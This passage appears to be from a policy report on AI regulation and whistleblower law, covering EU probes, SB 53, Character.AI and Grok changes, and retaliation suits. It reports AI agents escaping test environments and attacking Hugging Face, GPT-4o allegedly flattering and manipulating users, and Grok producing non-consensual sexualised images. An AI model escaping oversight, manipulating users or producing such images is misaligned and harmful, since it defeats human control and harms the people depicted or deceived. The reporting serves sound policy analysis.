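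Those 30 companies provide rare evidence of how developers respond to a legal duty before anyone can enforce it. The requirement to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year, and they had apparently ignored both the rule and the invitation to discuss it. Some may not have had to comply yet, because models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027. It would be useful to know how many of the others publish a summary now that they could face a fine.

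In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, and later asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's questions, including how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The replies arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, so these replies should be more reliable than a blog post, though the public may never see them in full.

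Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

The case may be hard to win because the EU act exempts some research, and the agents escaped during testing, not while working for customers. The Commission could answer that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their own research. It also has to consider President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Campaigners and researchers, including Stuart Russell, have urged European leaders to use every available power, up to removing models from the market. They also point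 out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify those claims.

### Which pressure came first at Character.AI and xAI?

In two cases outside the frontier safety laws, companies visibly changed a product, so the timing can be examined more closely. Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters. In October 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI announced new protections for minors the same day. In December, days after families in Texas also sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

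These steps still let children hold open-ended conversations with the characters. That continued for most of 2025, while the pressure grew:

- In May a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead.
- In September the FTC ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protect children, and more families sued.
- On 13 October Newsom signed California's first law on companion chatbots.
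- On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

The next day, Character.AI said that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. The Senate bill probably didn't cause this, because a company can't plan such a change overnight. The lawsuits had been running longest, and by then the company faced a possible trial. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. No authority had fined it, and California's law did not require a ban. So the company was responding to both legal risk and publicity, and its earlier, smaller changes had followed the lawsuits most closely. The ban was also fairly cheap, since the company's chief executive said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users. How many children the ban protected depends on how many lied about their age.

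In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. About a week later the company announced parental controls. It may have been working on them already, but the lawsuit probably affected when it announced them.

xAI restricted its chatbot, Grok, within weeks. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Regulators in several countries demanded action. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for abuse rather than preventing it. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia soon did the same, and Britain's regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation on 14 January. Within hours,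 X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

X had probably begun preparing the change before the California investigation, when two countries had already cut off access, so the investigation may have been less decisive than this order of events suggests. The European Commission opened its formal investigation on 26 January, too late to have prompted the change, although it had ordered X to keep relevant documents before then. Moral outrage had been loud since the start of the month and grew alongside the official threats, so their effects are hard to separate.

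Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that xAI also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. This detail suggests that the law influenced the company, because conscience or concern for its reputation alone would have given it no reason to base the block on where the images are illegal.

Reuters reporters who tested Grok in the weeks after the restrictions still obtained sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the people shown had not agreed. Bonta kept his investigation open, saying that stopping did not excuse what the company had already done. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, so companies will have to act before there is an outcry.

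### Are executives now at risk?

Private plaintiffs and one state have sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the safety laws do not target. In November 2025 families and other users filed seven lawsuits in California against him and the company, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it flattered and manipulated people. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman. The state alleges that he and the company put speed and profit ahead of users' safety, the Associated Press (2026) reported. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over its chatbot.

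California's lawsuit names no executive, possibly because it is hard to prove what one person knew, but it leaves room to add up to 100 further defendants. The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) explains that, since January 2026, developers sued for harm in California can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. None of the cases against Altman has shown that naming him as a defendant had any effect beyond that of suing the company. Insurance may cover any loss to him even if the plaintiffs win, though the *Gantler* study suggests that exposure to lawsuits can make managers more careful anyway.

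### Why are developers asking for binding rules?

The federal government has more power over developers than it has used. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC can act against a company that misleads people about safety, for example by hiding known weaknesses. But its Facebook investigation took 16 months to reach a settlement, so a quick result is unlikely. Merken and Scarcella describe Senate proposals that would make developers report attempts by their models to evade human control, or show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm.

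Some developers now say they want stricter laws. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The behaviour of OpenAI's own agents a month earlier had shown why such monitoring was necessary. The request was a change of position for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

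The proposal also served OpenAI's interests. The company was already improving its monitoring after the attack, so a law would cost it little extra while forcing its rivals to spend money too. OpenAI's self-interest isn't a reason to reject the proposal, since a common rule reduces the disadvantage careful companies face.

Sceptics suspect that companies support modest rules to block stronger ones. A weak national law could override state laws, and the Trump administration has already tried to discourage states from regulating AI. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do the same. In its post, OpenAI described state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national framework. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator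 behind New York's RAISE Act.

The suspicion that companies want to prevent state regulation fits some of this record better than it fits OpenAI's August proposal, which would have strengthened a state law. But a company could ask California for a small improvement while hoping that Congress will replace the whole law. The practical test is whether a federal bill lets states set stricter rules. If Congress barred stricter state rules and required only published frameworks and incident reports, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.

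## Are AI whistleblowers protected, and what have their disclosures changed?

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. The agreement also barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed, so few outsiders knew about it until the news site Vox published the terms on 17 May.

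Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The day after the article appeared, Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing the clause, signed by senior executives including Altman. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

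### Did publicity or the law make OpenAI retreat?

The timing suggests that publicity did more than the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC to make OpenAI give way. The anonymous complaint became public only in July 2024, about seven weeks after the company had given way. It alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to ask permission before giving information to federal authorities and to waive their right to a whistleblower award. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism. No penalty has become public.

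If the allegations were right, the agreements were illegal from the start. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars companies from imposing agreements that stop people from reporting to the SEC. California's general whistleblower law also prohibits internal policies that prevent whistleblowing, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Neither rule had stopped OpenAI from using the agreements. Legal risk may still have made OpenAI back down sooner, because a court might well have refused to let a company reclaim pay its staff had already earned. OpenAI also had to keep recruiting researchers, who had just learned what they might have to sign when they left.

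The publicity seems to have influenced at least one other developer. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that some of the company's severance agreements had also banned criticism, but that it had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic began removing these terms on 1 June, two weeks after the Vox article.

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. By then it had faced the SEC complaint and questions from Senator Chuck Grassley as well as bad press, so its decision to publish is harder to attribute to publicity alone. In July 2025, OpenAI was still the only one of seven developers graded by the Future of Life Institute that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Employees and outsiders can use a published policy to check what a company promises, but not whether its managers keep those promises.

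### Dangers that break no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

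Their central point was that whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared involved no illegal act. For example, a developer might release a model even though tests suggest it could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. If no law forbids the release, an employee who tells the authorities hasn't reported a violation, and the employer may be free to fire them.

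California's general whistleblower law, which is narrower than New York's, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, either to the government or to someone with authority over them. But it does not protect reports of a serious risk to public safety that breaks no law, and it does not cover contractors, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The lack of cover for contractors matters because AI companies often use them for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

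New safety rules narrow this gap by making some dangerous conduct illegal. For example, a large developer that ignores its own safety framework now violates SB 53, so any employee in California who reports this can rely on the general law. But a company can still weaken its framework, and an employee who thinks the new version is reckless has no violation to report.

### Who can report what?

The table compares the main protections with the SEC's award programme.

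| Law | Whom it protects or pays | What they can report | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | Violations of any law | Damages through the courts |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers' employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | Court orders and legal costs |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others | Violations of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Remedies under national law |
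| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and "substantial and specific" dangers | Their job back and double back pay |
| SEC programme | Employees and outsiders with original information | Violations of securities law | 10–30% of the money collected if sanctions exceed $1 million, and protection for employees |

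SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents (CalMatters, 2025). An engineer in another department who sees alarming test results doesn't qualify. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities create a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, with the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* adds that employees can report such a risk to regulators, the attorney general or management; the law does not protect a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper.

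Within these limits, the protection is fairly strong. An employee only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is critical of the law overall but credits it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights at work.

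The law would protect more people if legislators had not narrowed it late in the process. The San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late concessions limited protection to selected safety staff and to disclosures about extreme risks. Wiener, who wrote the bill, could not recall key details of the changes when the outlet interviewed him that November. A safety researcher with evidence of a catastrophic risk did gain a right that the general law did not provide, so "illusion" is too strong. But employees have to judge in advance whether a danger is large enough, and those who guess wrong may have no protection.

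Illinois's AI act will require large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels from January 2028 and will prohibit retaliation. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and employees can't sue under it, according to the National Law Review. A dismissed employee would have to persuade the attorney general to act. They might do better under the state's general whistleblower law, which since 2025 has let workers sue over retaliation for reporting substantial and specific dangers to public safety. Companies that violate the AI act face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

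In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened a secure channel for such reports in November 2025. The directive still requires a violation of the law, but this is less of an obstacle than in America because the AI Act makes it a legal duty to address serious risks, so failing to deal with a known danger may itself be illegal. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. An employee in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but may struggle to enforce European rights against an American employer.

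### The federal bill

Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. Most importantly, it would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. The federal law protecting government employees who blow the whistle has used this phrase for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe.

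Sayidali and colleagues apply the test to the attack on Hugging Face. They think it unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who noticed beforehand that an agent might escape from its test environment and told a government body. The attack fell far short of SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But protection under SB 53 depends on the danger an employee reasonably foresees, not the harm that later occurs, so the employee could have argued that a worse escape was possible. The federal bill would not have required them to show a risk on that scale.

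An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employees could not sign these rights away. Employees would have six years to bring a claim, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains, whereas several federal safety statutes allow 180 days or less.

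Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter to Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Grassley could not schedule the necessary committee vote because he chairs a different committee. In June 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

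In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that one senator can block. He failed, and the bill was still pending in November. Talks on a broader AI safety bill were also going badly. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce one before the election.

Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the final version leaves out the whistleblower amendment, Grassley's bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

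Federal legislation could also weaken California's existing whistleblower protections. The Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, included whistleblower provisions, but its authors later split it into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Safety staff in California would lose rights if it replaced SB 53's protections without equivalent ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that one of its authors, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws.

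### Retaliation alleged and denied

Very few AI employees have publicly tested these protections. In June 2026, Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank, sued the company in a California state court. He says xAI fired him for repeatedly warning that its chatbot, Grok, lacked adequate safeguards.

According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim alleges that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Elon Musk's instructions to set up proper safety processes. He also alleges that Ba misrepresented figures to avoid an audit required by European law, and once told him that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim was due to present his safety findings to colleagues in mid-September 2025, but says Ba dismissed him before he could. Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, had commented when the suit became public, and no court had ruled on these claims.

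Kim can't rely on SB 53, which took effect more than three months after his dismissal. He is suing under California's older whistleblower protections, which normally require an employee to have reported something illegal. This is probably why he alleges in his complaint that the lack of safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, such as discrimination, and not just that Grok is dangerous. He is also asking for punitive damages, which Johnson, Schwab and Koval linked to larger safety gains in other industries.

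In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to these objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this alone discourages other employees from speaking up. SB 53 was in force by then but may not have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot can be serious without meeting the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

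OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Two of them say they lost their jobs over their communication with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if they are right, SB 53 would not protect that communication, because it covers only reports to regulators and to people inside the company with authority to act.

A handful of disputes can't show how common retaliation is, because some employees settle in private and others expect to lose their jobs and never speak up. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly anonymous summaries of the reports received under SB 53, which should give a better idea of how often people use the law.

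New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has issued a public alert encouraging people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through her office's confidential portal. According to Mondaq, she can already use New York's data security law and the federal law against hacking, and the RAISE Act will add to her powers in January. The alert doesn't give employees any new rights, but it may persuade some that an official will read their complaint.

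### What followed public warnings?

Some of the most influential disclosures revealed no secrets. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported a broader reaction in Congress than earlier warnings had received. Even politicians who rarely joined debates about AI called for new rules.

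The same week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, and California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Coxon's warning can't have caused the California law, because the legislature had already passed it. The attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI its own reasons to change position. The warning seems to have affected what lawmakers said more than what they did. Grassley's attempt to protect AI whistleblowers failed later that month.

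There is more reason to think the "Right to Warn" letter changed the law. Digital Watch describes SB 53 as a response to calls from industry insiders, including former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind who had drawn attention to restrictive exit agreements. But before the letter appeared, Wiener had put whistleblower protections into SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. The letter probably strengthened the case for an idea legislators were already considering.

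These disclosures changed employment contracts and contributed to legislation. No developer is publicly known to have cancelled a dangerous release because an employee reported it to a regulator. Such a case might never become public, since a company that quietly fixes a problem has no reason to announce who found it. In other industries, injury rates fell after workers gained legal protection, but there is not yet comparable evidence from AI.

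### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A rival that learns how a developer trains its models can copy expensive research. If an employee publishes the details of a security flaw before the company fixes it, criminals can exploit it. Staff may write less candid safety assessments if they expect the press to publish them.

"A Right to Warn" accepts much of this, agreeing that companies should be able to protect trade secrets and that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. It asks that employees be free to disclose such information publicly only if no adequate private channel exists.

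Confidentiality is a stronger argument against publishing information than against reporting it to a regulator. Federal law lets people give trade secrets to government officials in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law, but it doesn't clearly protect someone who reports a danger that is legal. Confidentiality also doesn't justify OpenAI's old ban on criticism, which would have applied even to a former employee who used only public information.

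Regulators should have secure systems and skilled staff, because officials might leak what they receive or lack the expertise to judge it. A company could still object on these grounds, but they don't explain why it should decide which warnings reach regulators.

### What do AI laws lack?

None of the AI laws or bills discussed here offers whistleblowers a financial award. Awards have produced more fraud cases without an obvious loss of quality, but copying the SEC's programme would achieve little in California. The SEC makes awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, and SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. Without that threshold, the SEC's 10% to 30% share of the maximum penalty would be only $100,000 to $300,000. To match the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, the state would have to collect $6.7 million at 30% or $20 million at 10%. A fixed payment would suit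 AI safety better than a percentage, because there may be no penalty to share if a whistleblower warns early.

AI employees can sometimes seek awards under older laws. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so someone who shows that it misled those shareholders about safety might qualify for an SEC award. The False Claims Act could apply if a developer deceived the government about a product it sold, and Legal 500 gives the example of companies that exaggerate their use of AI. But both laws reward people for exposing deception, so they don't cover a developer that is reckless without lying to anyone.

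The federal proposals also do less than the SEC to prevent companies from silencing people. They would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but that helps only people who have already decided to speak. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that found sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. Under Rule 21F-17, the SEC can fine a company just for imposing such an agreement, and one case ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also forbids these contracts, but only for the safety staff and subjects it covers.

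Developers also depend on independent researchers to find weaknesses, but can cut off their access if the findings are inconvenient. The federal proposals would not protect unpaid academics and volunteers, whereas the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years. The European directive covers volunteers and contractors, but may not cover researchers who have no working relationship with the developer.

Equity may be the most important omission. Many AI employees receive much of their pay in shares that they can sell only when the company arranges a sale. A private company can punish current employees, or people who left years ago, by excluding them from these sales. Suppose an employee earns a salary of $300,000, holds $2 million in shares and loses both. If it takes a year to win the case, double back pay under the federal bill would be $600,000, less than a third of the value of the shares. A court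 might also order the company to return the shares, but Sayidali and colleagues think the bills leave this unclear. They propose adding one sentence that defines taking back equity as retaliation. Anthropic's stock market listing should reduce this pressure on its staff, who will eventually be able to sell their shares without the company's help.
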